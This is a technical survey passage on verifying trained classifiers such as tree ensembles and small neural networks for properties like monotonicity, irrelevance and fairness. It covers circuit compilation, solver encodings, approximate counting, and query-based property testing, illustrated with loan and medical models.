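The table shows that a deterministic circuit can be counted in one pass but may be hard to test for equivalence, although counting is usually the harder task. We can use counting to test irrelevance with a very small risk of error. We give each of the other features a random probability and compute the weighted share of the class with the tested feature fixed to 0 and then to 1. If the feature is irrelevant, the two shares are equal for any choice of probabilities, so unequal shares prove that it is relevant. If it is relevant,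 the shares are different polynomials in these probabilities, which rarely agree at a random point. With 100 features, exact arithmetic and a million possible values for each probability, the risk of missing a relevant feature is less than one in 10,000.

### The size of the compiled circuit

Compilation does not remove the hardness. De Colnet and Marquis show that for some random forests, every equivalent decomposable circuit is exponentially larger than the forest, so no compiler can produce a small one. Their argument combines an earlier result, that some lists of clauses have no small decomposable circuit, with the fact that a forest can represent any list of clauses. Unlike intractability results based on NP-hardness, theirs does not depend on an unproved assumption.

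A poor choice of target can make a circuit enormous even when a small one exists. Consider a classifier with 101 features that answers "yes" if most of them are present. A random forest can represent it with 101 trees that each test one feature, for a total of 303 nodes. A single decision tree must test at least 51 features on every branch, because the majority is undecided until then, so it has at least 2^51 (about 2 × 10^15) branches. An ordered decision diagram needs at most 5,151 decision nodes, because it can merge paths that test the same features and find the same number present.

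Audemard and colleagues conclude from their table that decision trees are "highly intelligible" and the other models are not. This example also qualifies that conclusion, because they measure time relative to the size of the model. A decision tree passes all nine tests partly because it spells out cases that other models express briefly, and even a linear-time query is impractical on a tree with 10^15 branches.

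Compilation can also make a classifier smaller. The section on irrelevance described a classifier that accepts an application if it has an odd number of features. A decision diagram for this classifier needs only two nodes per feature, to track whether the number so far is odd or even. According to de Colnet and Marquis, boosted trees for the same function must grow exponentially with the number of features. The size of a compiled circuit therefore depends on the function the classifier computes, and can't reliably be predicted from the size of the original model.

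Whether compilation is worthwhile also depends on the number of questions. A model needs to be compiled only once, and each query afterwards takes little time if the circuit is small. An auditor who wants to know the frequency, direction and relevance of all twenty features in an application can use the same circuit for all sixty questions. For a single question about income, it would usually be better to give the original model to a solver.

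### Compiling neurons and small networks

A neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can be compiled like the majority classifier, by tracking the running total instead of the number of features. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 if 1.15*a* + 0.95*b* − 1.05*c* is at least 0.52. This happens when *a* and *b* are both 1, or when only one of them is 1 and *c* is 0. A small circuit can represent these conditions without the weights.

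In the worst case, the diagram for a neuron with *n* inputs has on the order of 2^(*n*/2) nodes, or about 3 × 10^38 for 256 inputs. The algorithm that achieves this bound was originally designed for naive Bayes classifiers, which are also weighted sums. If the weights are whole numbers, the number of nodes is at most roughly *n* times the sum of the weights' absolute values, because different paths often reach the same total. For 256 inputs, this limit is about 6.5 million nodes with weights of up to two digits and more than 6 billion with weights of up to five.

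Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that distinguish handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. A neuron with weights rounded to two digits told 0 from 1 with 98.6 percent accuracy, and rounding to one digit still gave about 97.8 percent. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits in the weights, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding therefore made compilation possible with little loss of accuracy. But the rounded neuron may classify some instances differently from the original, so a proof about it is only useful to a bank that deploys the rounded version.

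They also compiled complete networks with two layers of image filters. Each neuron in these networks has at most nine inputs, so it was possible to compile it exactly, without rounding. The compiled circuits were small:

| Task | Test accuracy | Nodes in the circuit | Size of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

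The two networks for 1 and 2 are the ones whose robustness Darwiche compared. They differed only in their random seed, yet one circuit is eight times as large as the other, which again makes it difficult to predict from a model's design whether compilation will succeed. The networks are tiny by current standards, with 49 neurons in the first layer, nine in the second and one at the output. They were trained with sigmoidal units, which the researchers then replaced with units that output only 0 or 1, so the circuits describe the modified networks.

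The circuit for 0 and 1 made it possible to answer three of this report's questions for every pixel. When all 2^256 possible images are counted equally, pixels in the middle are somewhat more often white among the images that the network labels 1. Most pixels were monotone or anti-monotone, and others were irrelevant.

The filters are sized so that they do not reach 87 of the 256 pixels, at the right and bottom edges, and these pixels are irrelevant whatever the network learns. Another block of irrelevant pixels lies near the middle. These pixels do enter the network, but they all feed into one second-layer unit that the compiled output neuron does not depend on. They have weights but no effect, like the feature *c* in the sum 5*a* + 5*b* + *c*.

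### Questions that users write themselves

A fixed list of queries cannot cover every expectation, so Arenas and colleagues developed query languages. One of them, FOIL, is based on first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there is". Its formulas describe applications that may be only partly filled in. They can express that a complete application gets a "yes", and that one application contains all the entries of another. This is enough to define the irrelevance of a feature *x*: for every two complete applications that differ only in *x*, if one gets a "yes", so does the other. A FOIL formula is either true or false, so it can test whether a feature is mandatory but cannot return a frequency.

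Users can write any question, including very hard ones. A question's difficulty depends mostly on how often it switches between "for every" and "there is". Irrelevance and monotonicity use only "for every", so one counterexample disproves them. Now suppose a bank fears that its classifier has a loophole, and asks whether there is a way to fill in three particular entries that gets a loan for every applicant. To confirm the loophole, the bank has to find values for those entries and then prove that every applicant who uses them gets a loan.

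Wurm studies this question as the search for a backdoor in a ReLU network, meaning a fixed patch on an image that forces a certain label whatever the rest of the image shows. If the patch's entries come from a finite list of values, the problem is complete for the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes that starts with NP and co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that each level is harder than the one below. If they are right, no method can find such backdoors in all networks with a polynomial number of calls to a solver for ordinary verification questions and a polynomial amount of other work. More generally, Wurm shows that a question about the inputs of a fixed ReLU network is at most at the level equal to its number of alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is".

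The same question is easier on a decision tree. Once we have chosen the three entries, we can condition the tree on them and look for a remaining "no" branch in one pass, so a solver only has to search for the entries. This is why Arenas and colleagues (2026) need a quick check of partly completed applications for their result about a fixed number of solver calls. That number can still grow with the question, and each call may take a long time.

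## Checking trained tree ensembles and neural networks

To check a trained model with a solver instead of compiling it, an auditor needs a formula that describes a violation. As in the earlier tests for irrelevance and monotonicity, the formula contains two copies of the model whose inputs match on every feature except the one under test.

As an example, suppose a bank adds up the outputs of two trees and grants a loan if the total is above 0. Income and savings are in thousands:

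- Tree 1 adds 2 if income is at least 40. Below that, it adds 1 if savings are at least 5 and subtracts 3 if they are not.
- Tree 2 adds 1 if income is below 60 and subtracts 3 otherwise.

### From a model to a formula

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, writes each tree as a nested if-then-else expression. Tree 1 becomes

if income < 40 then (if savings < 5 then −3 else 1) else 2,

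and the score is the sum of the expressions for all the trees. To test whether income is monotone for "grant", we write the score once with the variable income₁ and once with income₂, use the same variable for savings in both, and require that

income₁ < income₂, score₁ > 0 and score₂ ≤ 0.

Incomes of 50 and 70 meet all three constraints. Their scores are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 3 = −1, so only the applicant with the lower income gets the loan.

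The other expectations need only small changes to the constraints. For anti-monotonicity, the first constraint becomes income₁ > income₂. For irrelevance, we drop that constraint, because any two incomes that lead to different labels are a counterexample. To test the score instead of the label, we keep the first constraint and replace the other two with score₁ > score₂.

A formula is *satisfiable* if some values meet all its constraints, and *unsatisfiable* if none do. These constraints describe a violation, so the expectation fails if the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the expectation holds for all instances within the ranges that the formula allows.

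Suppose Tree 2 subtracted only 1 for incomes of 60 or more. The bank would then refuse only applicants with an income below 40 and savings below 5. If the richer applicant of a pair is refused, the poorer one is too, because they have the same savings. So no pair can violate the expectation, and the formula is unsatisfiable. The test of the score is still satisfiable, because the score falls from 3 to 1 when income reaches 60.

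Two kinds of solver are common for such formulas. *SMT solvers*, such as Z3, combine logic with arithmetic and accept the if-then-else expressions directly. *Mixed-integer programming* solvers, such as the commercial program Gurobi, accept only linear inequalities, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For mixed-integer solvers, each split becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, and each leaf gets a variable that shows whether the input reaches it. Some inequalities ensure that exactly one leaf per tree is reached, and others keep the splits consistent, so that an income below 40 is also below 60. The score is then a weighted sum of the leaf variables.

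A ReLU unit in a neural network also has two cases. If *z* is its weighted input and *h* its output, then either *z* ≥ 0 and *h* = *z*, or *z* ≤ 0 and *h* = 0. For mixed-integer programming, we first compute limits *L* and *U* between which *z* must lie, and then add a variable *s* that is 0 or 1 and the inequalities

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *U* *s* and *h* ≤ *z* − *L*(1 − *s*).

Setting *s* to 1 forces *h* to equal *z*, and setting *s* to 0 forces *h* to equal 0. If the limits show that *z* is never negative or never positive, the unit has only one case and doesn't need *s*. Good limits can therefore make the problem much smaller.

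### Differences between the formula and the running model

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on the two inputs. A proof is harder to check, and it is reliable only if the model was translated correctly into a formula. Kumar points out that with boosted trees it is easy to leave out the base score, a constant that XGBoost stores separately from the trees. Omitting it doesn't affect a test of whether the score is monotone, but it can change the labels.

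The other error concerns rounding. XGBoost stores numbers in 32 bits, so a threshold of 0.1 becomes roughly 0.1000000015. The model rounds an input of 0.1 to the same number, so the input is not below the threshold. A solver that compares the unrounded input with the rounded threshold treats the input as below it and follows the wrong branch. Kumar therefore rounds thresholds and inputs to 32 bits and runs every counterexample through the original model. The model also rounds when it adds up the trees' outputs, so a proof about labels in exact arithmetic could still be wrong when the total is almost exactly at the decision threshold.

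### Sensitivity of tree ensembles

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) study a version of the irrelevance test for boosted trees in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. The user chooses one or more features, and their tool searches for two inputs that differ only in these features but get different labels, both with high confidence. In an example from their slides, the model confidently gives opposite answers for two 25-year-old male loan applicants, one who spends 55,000 and one who spends 50,000.

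Requiring confidence excludes pairs in which both scores are close to the threshold, where a slightly different model might have reversed either label. It also weakens the test, because a model that passes may still change some labels when the feature changes. Passing therefore does not prove that the feature is irrelevant.

Under this requirement, testing features one at a time is also no longer enough. Without it, if two features are each irrelevant, changing both can't change the label, because you can change them one after the other and neither change affects it. But suppose a pair of inputs counts only if one score is at least 1 and the other at most −1, and each of two features can lower the score by 1. From a score of 1, neither feature alone can bring the score down to −1, but the two together can. An auditor concerned about a group of features therefore has to test them together.

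*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* describes a tool that translates the trees into *pseudo-Boolean* constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of variables that are 0 or 1. Ahmad and colleagues report that the tool performed better than existing approaches on a set of boosted-tree models from the literature.

Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) continued this work with mixed-integer programming in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*. Their tool can also steer the search towards realistic inputs. They report results for models with more than two classes and for ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth eight. Such an ensemble can have 204,800 leaves, and the formula contains each leaf twice. However, the problem is NP-hard even for trees of depth one, so a much smaller model may still be too hard for the tool.

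### Glitches

A feature can fail the monotonicity test because of one broad, gentle decline in the score, which may be correct. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for a pattern that is harder to justify, which they call a *glitch*. As one feature increases slightly, the output falls and then rises again, or rises and then falls. In their example, a university rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

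Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs *x*⁻, *x* and *x*⁺ that differ in only one feature, with *x* between the other two. The output *f*(*x*) must be higher than both of the others or lower than both. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

min(|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁻)|, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁺)|) / |*x*⁺ − *x*⁻|.

If a feature has a glitch, the output is neither monotone nor anti-monotone in that feature, but the converse is false. In the fruit classifier, for example, the output for apples is neither monotone nor anti-monotone in sweetness, yet sweetness can't have a glitch because it is Boolean and a glitch requires three values.

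The search uses three copies of the model instead of two. Chandra and colleagues applied it to 15 models with between 4 and 1,000 trees. For each feature, they searched for a glitch above a small minimum magnitude, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per search. Gurobi settled about 98 percent of roughly 1,060 searches and found a glitch in nearly three quarters of them. Z3 was much slower, averaging 1,149 seconds per feature on one diabetes model with 20 trees, compared with 0.8 seconds for Gurobi. It timed out for every feature on ten of the 15 models. The models with 1,000 trees had a depth of only four or five, and those of depth eight had at most 302 trees.

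One of the glitches is in a model that estimates how likely a breast tumour is to be malignant. The model uses a feature that measures indentations in the outlines of the cells, which usually point towards cancer. As this feature rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the model's output drops from 0.80 to 0.29 and returns to 0.71. Three oncologists confirmed that this is an anomaly. The model does behave this way, but no patient could have exactly these measurements, because the input includes a standard error of −0.6 for the cells' radius and a standard error cannot be negative.

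Chandra and colleagues write that they know of no tool that automatically checks tree ensembles for monotonicity. Their own encoding could do this with one fewer copy, but they used random sampling instead and found violations at 0.6 to 35 percent of the sampled points, depending on the model.

### Checking a sum of trees one tree at a time

For a score that is a sum of trees, there is often a much faster way to prove monotonicity. Let the score be

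*f*(*x*) = *b* + *t*₁(*x*) + … + *t*ₘ(*x*),

where *b* is the base score and each *t* is the output of one tree. Take two inputs *x* and *x*′ that differ only in the tested feature, which is higher in *x*′. If every tree is monotone in this feature, then *t*ₖ(*x*) ≤ *t*ₖ(*x*′) for each tree *k*. Adding up these inequalities gives *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′), so the sum is monotone too. The label is then monotone at every threshold. The same argument applies to a random forest, since the number of "yes" votes cannot fall if no tree changes its vote from "yes" to "no".

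Kumar compared the two approaches on a model with 100 trees that predicts where an earthquake will make the ground spread sideways. The expectation was that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. Z3 took 480 seconds to prove this with two copies of the whole model. Checking each tree separately gave the same result in 0.6 seconds altogether. These checks don't require a solver, because comparing the branches within each tree is enough.

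The proof also holds under rounding, which causes problems elsewhere. Rounding can make two different totals equal, but it never reverses their order. The rounded score is therefore monotone too, as long as the program adds the trees' outputs in the same order each time.

If one of the trees fails the check, however, the sum may still be monotone. Here is an example with two trees:

| Income | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
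|---|---|---|---|
| below 50 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Tree B's output falls as income rises, but Tree A's rises by more, so the sum rises from 2 to 4. This works only because both trees change at the same income. If Tree B's output fell at an income of 40 instead, raising an applicant's income from 39 to 41 would lower her score from 2 to 1.

A failed check can therefore lead directly to a counterexample. If a tree's output falls at a threshold that no other tree uses for that feature, no other tree can offset the drop, so the score is not monotone. A Boolean feature has only one threshold, which all the trees share, so other trees may offset the drop, and a failed check does not determine whether the score is monotone.

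The shortcut works best for models that were forced to be monotone during training. Kumar's 100-tree model was trained this way, using XGBoost's option to restrict the direction of a feature's effect as it builds the trees. The check then confirms that the restriction worked. When Kumar trained the model without this restriction, Z3 found a violation within a second, in which raising the peak ground acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15. Ensembles that are monotone as a whole but contain some non-monotone trees remain difficult to check.

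### Certifying that a neural network is monotone

A neural network is not a sum of small trees, but we can examine the slope of its score. If the derivative of the score with respect to a feature is never negative, raising the feature never lowers the score. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the derivative is

∂*f*/∂*x* = Σ *v*ᵢ *w*ᵢ *s*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight from the feature to unit *i*, *v*ᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If no product *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ is negative, the network is certainly monotone in the feature. Trained networks usually contain products of both signs, so we need to know which units can be on together.

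A quick method is to assume the worst for each unit separately. Unless the limits on its input rule this out, we count every unit with a negative product as on and every unit with a positive product as off. If the resulting sum is still not negative, the network is monotone. The method may fail even when the network is monotone, as in this example with two inputs between 0 and 1:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *x* + *y* − 0.5) − max(0, *x* + *y* − 1).

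The derivative with respect to *x* is *s*₁ − *s*₂. Each unit can be on or off, so the quick method gives a lower bound of −1, which does not prove monotonicity. But the second unit is on only if *x* + *y* is above 1, and then the first unit is on too, so the derivative is always 0 or 1. We can prove this by computing a separate bound for each state of the second unit.

Mixed-integer programming covers all such cases. The solver minimises the derivative over all on/off patterns that some input can produce, and if the minimum is at least 0, the network is monotone. Liu, Han and colleagues introduced this approach in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020). They train a network with a penalty for negative slopes, try to certify it, and train it again with a larger penalty if certification fails.

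In deeper networks, the derivative contains products of on/off variables from different layers, which makes the minimisation harder. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the network into blocks of two layers and certify each block separately. A chain of monotone blocks is monotone, just as a sum of monotone trees is. But, as with trees, the whole can be monotone even when its parts are not, because two blocks that each reverse the direction of their input restore it when combined.

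Derivatives of the score are less useful for testing whether a feature is irrelevant to the label, because the feature may slightly affect the score everywhere without ever changing the label. Tools for this test therefore compare two copies of the network. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* describes two that look for fairness violations. Fairify, by Biswas and Rajan (2023), removes neurons that remain inactive and then uses an SMT solver. A tool by Athavale and colleagues (2024) extends an existing verifier to two inputs. It considers only predictions that the network makes with enough confidence, using a linear approximation of the function that computes confidence.

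FairQuant, a newer tool by Kim, Wang and Wang (2025), divides the input space into regions. It certifies some regions as fair, finds violations in others, and splits the rest further. When it reaches its round limit, it reports the remaining inputs as undecided. According to *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, FairQuant cannot take confidence into account.

### What a timeout means

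A verification method is *sound* if the expectation holds whenever the method reports a proof. It is *complete* if it eventually settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Checking trees one at a time and bounding a derivative by assuming the worst case for each unit are both sound but not complete. For tree ensembles, the formula with two copies is both sound and complete, apart from rounding. Kumar notes that the solver's procedure for such formulas always terminates, but it may take too long to be practical.

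If the solver reaches its time limit, a counterexample may still exist. Solvers often find violations quickly and spend most of their time on proofs, but some violations take much longer to find. In Kumar's experiments, Z3 found the violations in the unrestricted boosted trees within a second. It took 1,331 seconds to find a violation of a different expectation in another kind of additive model, so reporting that no violation existed after a ten-minute search would have been wrong.

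A search for the worst violation can be useful even if it doesn't finish, because the largest violation found so far is a lower limit on the size of the worst one. Chandra and colleagues ran out of time on five of their 15 models while looking for the largest glitch. The glitches Gurobi had already found were valid, but larger ones may exist.

### Measuring how much of the input space is affected

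A single counterexample does not show how widespread a violation is. For a Boolean feature, we can measure how widespread it is by the share of pairs in which the label changes, as with the hollyhocks. For a numerical feature, we can use the share of inputs whose label depends on it. In the example with two trees, savings affect the label only if income is below 40, which is 20 percent of the input space if incomes range from 0 to 200.

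*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* presents a method called BoxQTE that can compute this share exactly. It uses the fact that a tree ensemble divides the input space into boxes within which the score is constant. The two trees produce four boxes:

| Box | Income | Savings | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 40 | below 5 | −2 | refuse |
| 2 | below 40 | 5 or more | 2 | grant |
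| 3 | 40 to 60 | any | 3 | grant |
| 4 | 60 or more | any | −1 | refuse |

For each box, a solver looks for boxes with a different label that an applicant could reach by changing only her savings. Applicants in boxes 1 and 2 can reach each other's box, but those in boxes 3 and 4 cannot leave theirs. The affected share is therefore the combined volume of boxes 1 and 2, which is 20 percent of the total. In larger models, applicants in only part of a box may be able to reach one with a different label, and the method then counts only that part.

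BoxQTE also gives lower and upper bounds on the affected share while it runs. After it has checked only box 4, which makes up 70 percent of the space, the bounds are 0 and 30 percent. Checking the largest boxes first narrows the bounds quickly. In one experiment, they were 0.014 apart after 250 seconds with this order and 0.605 apart without it.

The experiments used boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth three, trained on five common datasets. BoxQTE finished in all 25 settings within the ten-minute limit and took 131 seconds on average. In a German credit model, changing an applicant's sex could change the label for 2.2 percent of possible inputs. In a model that predicts which customers will accept a bank's offer, changing the customer's age could change the label for 8.2 percent of possible inputs. Neither sex nor race had any effect in a model that predicts income from census data. These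 models are small, and the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

Fifteen of the 25 settings also let the other numerical features vary by up to a tenth of their range. With this tolerance, any threshold that affects the label produces counterexamples, because applicants just above and just below it count as similar. BoxQTE can therefore leave out inputs for which the model's confidence is low.

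*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* uses an approximate method to handle larger models. Its tool, XCount, counts cells instead of measuring volume. Each feature's thresholds divide its range into intervals, and a cell combines one interval from each feature. The two trees have three income intervals and two savings intervals, so there are six cells. Savings affect the label in two of them, so the share is one third instead of 20 percent. As with unweighted frequencies, adding a threshold that affects no decision can change this share. The share of cells therefore doesn't measure the share of possible inputs or of real applicants.

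XCount also compares scores instead of labels. It counts a cell if crossing at most *d* thresholds of the tested features can change the score by more than a chosen amount *G*. The paper's example has two features with two thresholds each, which gives nine cells. With *d* = 1 and *G* = 80, two cells qualify, because crossing the one threshold between them changes the score from −15 to 70.

To count the cells, XCount breaks the problem into parts. Each part fixes the tested features to one pair of settings and uses a decision diagram to find the values of the other features that cause a violation. The parts overlap, since one cell can form violations with several others, so adding up the counts would give too high a total. XCount avoids this with a random sample:

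1. It keeps a sample in which each violating cell found so far appears *p* times on average. At first *p* is 1.
2. When it turns to a new part, it deletes from the sample all cells that belong to this part, then draws new ones from the part at the rate *p*. Each cell is thus in the sample only because of the last part that contains it, and overlaps do no harm.
3. Whenever the sample would become too large, it discards each entry with probability 1/2 and halves *p*.
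4. At the end, it divides the size of the sample by *p*. For example, 5,000 entries with *p* = 1/1,024 give an estimate of 5,120,000 cells.

The estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ that the user chooses. Unless the number of parts is astronomically large, the limit on the sample is

12 ln(24/δ) / ε²,

or about 6,577 entries when both are 0.1. Reducing the risk of a wrong estimate from one in ten to one in a thousand does not quite double this number, but reducing the error from 10 percent to 1 percent multiplies it by a hundred.

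The paper suggests that a regulator could limit the share of the input space that is sensitive, for instance to 1 percent. If the estimate has an error of up to 10 percent, the true share is at most the estimate divided by 0.9. A model with an estimate of 0.9 percent or less passes, and one with an estimate above 1.1 percent fails. For an estimate in between, the bank has to repeat the count with a smaller ε.

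With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, while the best general-purpose counter solved 721. The models had 10 to 100 trees of depth three to six. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems on models with more than 400 different thresholds. Where an exact count was available, 99 percent of the estimates were within 10 percent of it. These experiments tested one feature at a time and set *d* to 1, so an input could cross only one threshold. Testing whether a feature is irrelevant would require letting it take any value, which creates many more pairs of settings to examine.

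Developers can also use the counts to compare models. In another experiment on the census data, the researchers trained boosted trees with increasingly strong *regularization*, a penalty that discourages unnecessary splits. They divided the input space using the thresholds of all the models together, so that the counts were comparable. Predictive performance hardly changed as the penalty rose, but the number of sensitive cells tended to fall.

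## Testing a model that can only be queried

The solvers in the last section need the model's trees or weights, but a bank that buys its classifier from a vendor may get only an interface that takes an application and returns a label or a score. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that query-only access is also common for commercial models in medicine.

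An auditor who can only query a classifier can show a violation by submitting both applications of a pair and comparing the answers, but she can rarely prove that there are no violations. Suppose a classifier with twenty Boolean features has granted a loan to every application she has tried. If she has left out one application with a high income, the classifier might refuse it and still grant its low-income counterpart. She would have to submit all 524,288 high-income applications to prove that income is monotone, and all 1,048,576 applications to prove that it is irrelevant.

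She can use fewer queries only if she assumes something about the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) likewise notes that, for software in general, nobody can be sure that a model learned by querying a system is correct without making strong and usually unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the system's number of internal states.

### What random pairs can rule out

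The simplest test randomly draws pairs that differ only in the feature of interest. If a share *r* of all pairs are violations, the probability that *N* independent draws include no violations is (1 − *r*)^*N*. This falls to 5 percent when *r* is about ln(20)/*N*, or 3/*N*. An auditor who finds no violations in *N* pairs can therefore be 95 percent confident that the violation rate is below about 3/*N*. After 10,000 pairs the limit is 0.03 percent, so about 157 of the 524,288 pairs could still be violations.

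Random testing finds common violations quickly. Chandra and colleagues found violations at 0.6 percent of the sampled points in the tree ensemble that had the fewest. Even for that ensemble, testing about 490 points would have given a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

Rare violations are another matter. Suppose incomes range from 0 to 200,000, savings from 0 to 100,000 and ages from 18 to 98. A model grants everybody a loan except 47-year-olds with an income between 60,000 and 60,500 and savings between 5,000 and 5,200. A random pair has one age, one amount of savings and two incomes. It is a violation if the age and savings fall in these ranges, the higher income is in the refused band and the lower one is below it. The probability is

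1/80 × 0.002 × (2 × 0.0025 × 0.3) = 3.75 × 10^−8,

or about one in 27 million. With 10,000 pairs, the auditor has a 0.04 percent chance of finding the fault, and she would need 80 million pairs for a 95 percent chance. The fault could still affect real people, because an applicant who enters an income of exactly 60,000 and savings of exactly 5,000 is in the refused region, and round figures are common on application forms. The 3/*N* bound applies only to the distribution from which the auditor draws her pairs.

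An assumption about the model can support a much stronger conclusion than the bound alone. Suppose the vendor guarantees that the model is a single decision tree over Boolean features with at most five tests on any branch. The two applications in a violating pair follow different branches, and each branch tests income and at most four other features. At most eight other features therefore need particular values, so if any violations exist, they make up at least 1 in 2^8 = 256 pairs. If 766 random pairs contain no violation, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that none exists. This doesn't help with a large ensemble, in which a violation may depend on every other feature.

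### Distance from monotonicity

Researchers in *property testing* study how few queries are enough to distinguish functions that have a property from functions that are far from having it. For monotonicity, the distance is the smallest share of instances whose labels we must change to make the function monotone in every feature. If the user expects a feature to be anti-monotone, we first swap its values. In the fruit classifier, the apple class becomes monotone if we add the sweet, green, round fruit, so its distance is 1/8. The banana class contains all four fruits that are not round and none of their round counterparts. We have to change one label in each of these four pairs, so its distance is 1/2.

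A function is *ε-far* from monotone if its distance from monotone is at least ε. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a tester as an algorithm that accepts a monotone function and rejects an ε-far one, each with probability at least 2/3. The tester may give either answer for any other function.

Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron began this line of research in 1998 with the *edge tester*, whose full analysis they published in 2000. It works as follows:

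1. Pick one of the *n* features at random, and pick random values for all the others.
2. Query the two instances that have these values and differ only in the chosen feature.
3. If the instance without the feature gets a "yes" and the one with it gets a "no", reject the function.
4. Otherwise start again, and accept the function if a fixed number of rounds produce no violation.

The edge tester never rejects a monotone function, and each rejection comes with a counterexample. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) presents the proof that a single round rejects an ε-far function with probability at least ε/*n*, so 3*n*/ε rounds reject such a function with at least 95 percent probability. With twenty features and ε = 1 percent, this takes 6,000 rounds of two queries each, or 12,000 queries in total.

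The edge tester can't do much better than this. For example, a classifier that answers "yes" exactly when one particular feature is absent has a distance of 1/2, the highest possible, but a round finds a violation only if it picks that feature, which has a probability of 1/*n*. Pairs that are further apart improve the odds. If there are 100 features and the second instance has ten more than the first, the chance that the relevant one is among the ten is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. But the pairs can't be too far apart. With 100 features, most instances have between 40 and 60 of them, so a pair that differs in many more than √*n* features has to include an atypical instance.

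*A o(n) monotonicity tester for Boolean functions over the hypercube* (2013) used such pairs to reduce the dependence on the number of features from *n* to *n*^(7/8). Later work lowered the exponent to 5/6, and Khot, Minzer and Safra reduced the number of queries to about √*n*/ε². Chen and colleagues have shown that the exponent cannot fall below 1/2, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers.

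Their proof uses two families of functions that divide most of the typical instances into a huge number of small regions. In one family, the label is constant within each region and the function is monotone. In the other, the label in each region equals a secret feature or its opposite, and the function is often far from monotone. To tell the families apart, a tester has to query two instances in the same region that differ in the secret feature. But changing many more than √*n* features almost always leads out of the region, so each query tests only about √*n* of the *n* features that could be the secret one.

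For a bank, the old tester usually has the better bound. With twenty features and ε = 1 percent, *n*/ε is 2,000, while √*n*/ε² is about 45,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer bound is lower only when *n* exceeds 1/ε², or 10,000 features here.

An auditor who cares only about income needs far fewer queries than either bound suggests. The pairs that differ only in income do not overlap, so changing one label in each violating pair makes the classifier monotone in income, and the distance is exactly half the violation rate. If 150 random pairs contain no violation, she can be 95 percent confident that the distance is below 1 percent.

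A classifier that is close to monotone can still have serious faults for some applicants. Suppose a classifier with twenty features refuses only ten kinds of applicant, all with a high income, and accepts the rest. Its distance from monotonicity is about 0.001 percent, and 6,000 rounds of the edge tester have only about a 6 percent chance of finding a violation.

Distance also counts every instance equally, whereas the bank may want to weight instances by how often they occur. *Testable Testing* (2026) studies testers for other distributions. Its method for monotonicity relies on learning a monotone approximation from samples. If the features are numerical and independent, it needs on the order of 2 to the power √*n*/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With twenty features and ε = 10 percent, √*n*/ε is about 45. This is far fewer samples than the method would need without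 any assumption about the distribution, but still too many to be practical.

### Searching an approximation for counterexamples

Random tests ignore what earlier answers have revealed about the model. Sharma and Wehrheim use those answers in a method they call *verification-based testing*:

1. Query the model on random inputs and some training cases, and train a decision tree on its answers.
2. Translate the tree into a formula and have the solver Z3 look for a pair that violates monotonicity.
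3. Collect more such pairs by forbidding the values already found, or by negating the conditions on the branches that the pair followed.
4. Submit these candidates to the real model, and stop if it confirms one.
5. If it confirms none, add its answers to the training data wherever the tree was wrong, train a new tree and repeat.

The method produces no false alarms, since it reports a counterexample only if it holds on the real model. If Z3 proves that the tree is monotone, the search ends, but the proof applies only to the tree.

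Sharma and Wehrheim compared the method with two kinds of random testing on 90 models, which they made by applying nine learning algorithms to ten datasets. *Adaptive random testing* picks pairs that are far from those already tried, and *property-based testing* uses a standard tool to generate test inputs. Each method could try about 1,000 pairs per model.

| Method | Models with a confirmed violation |
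|---|---|
| Verification-based testing | 68 of 90 |
| Adaptive random testing | 58 of 90 |
| Property-based testing | 42 of 90 |

Verification-based testing was also the fastest method on every model, even though it has to train trees. But it missed violations that the random methods found in nine models. All nine came from two datasets on which the models had low accuracy, and the trees seem to have approximated these models poorly. Counting these nine, at least 77 of the 90 models were not monotone.

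Verification-based testing found violations in two of ten models trained with LightGBM's option to enforce monotonicity, after 18 and 35 rounds of retraining on average, while the random methods found none. A directed search helps most when violations are rare. However, it can find only faults that have affected some of the answers it has collected, and a first tree trained on random queries would almost certainly not reflect the refusal of the 47-year-olds.

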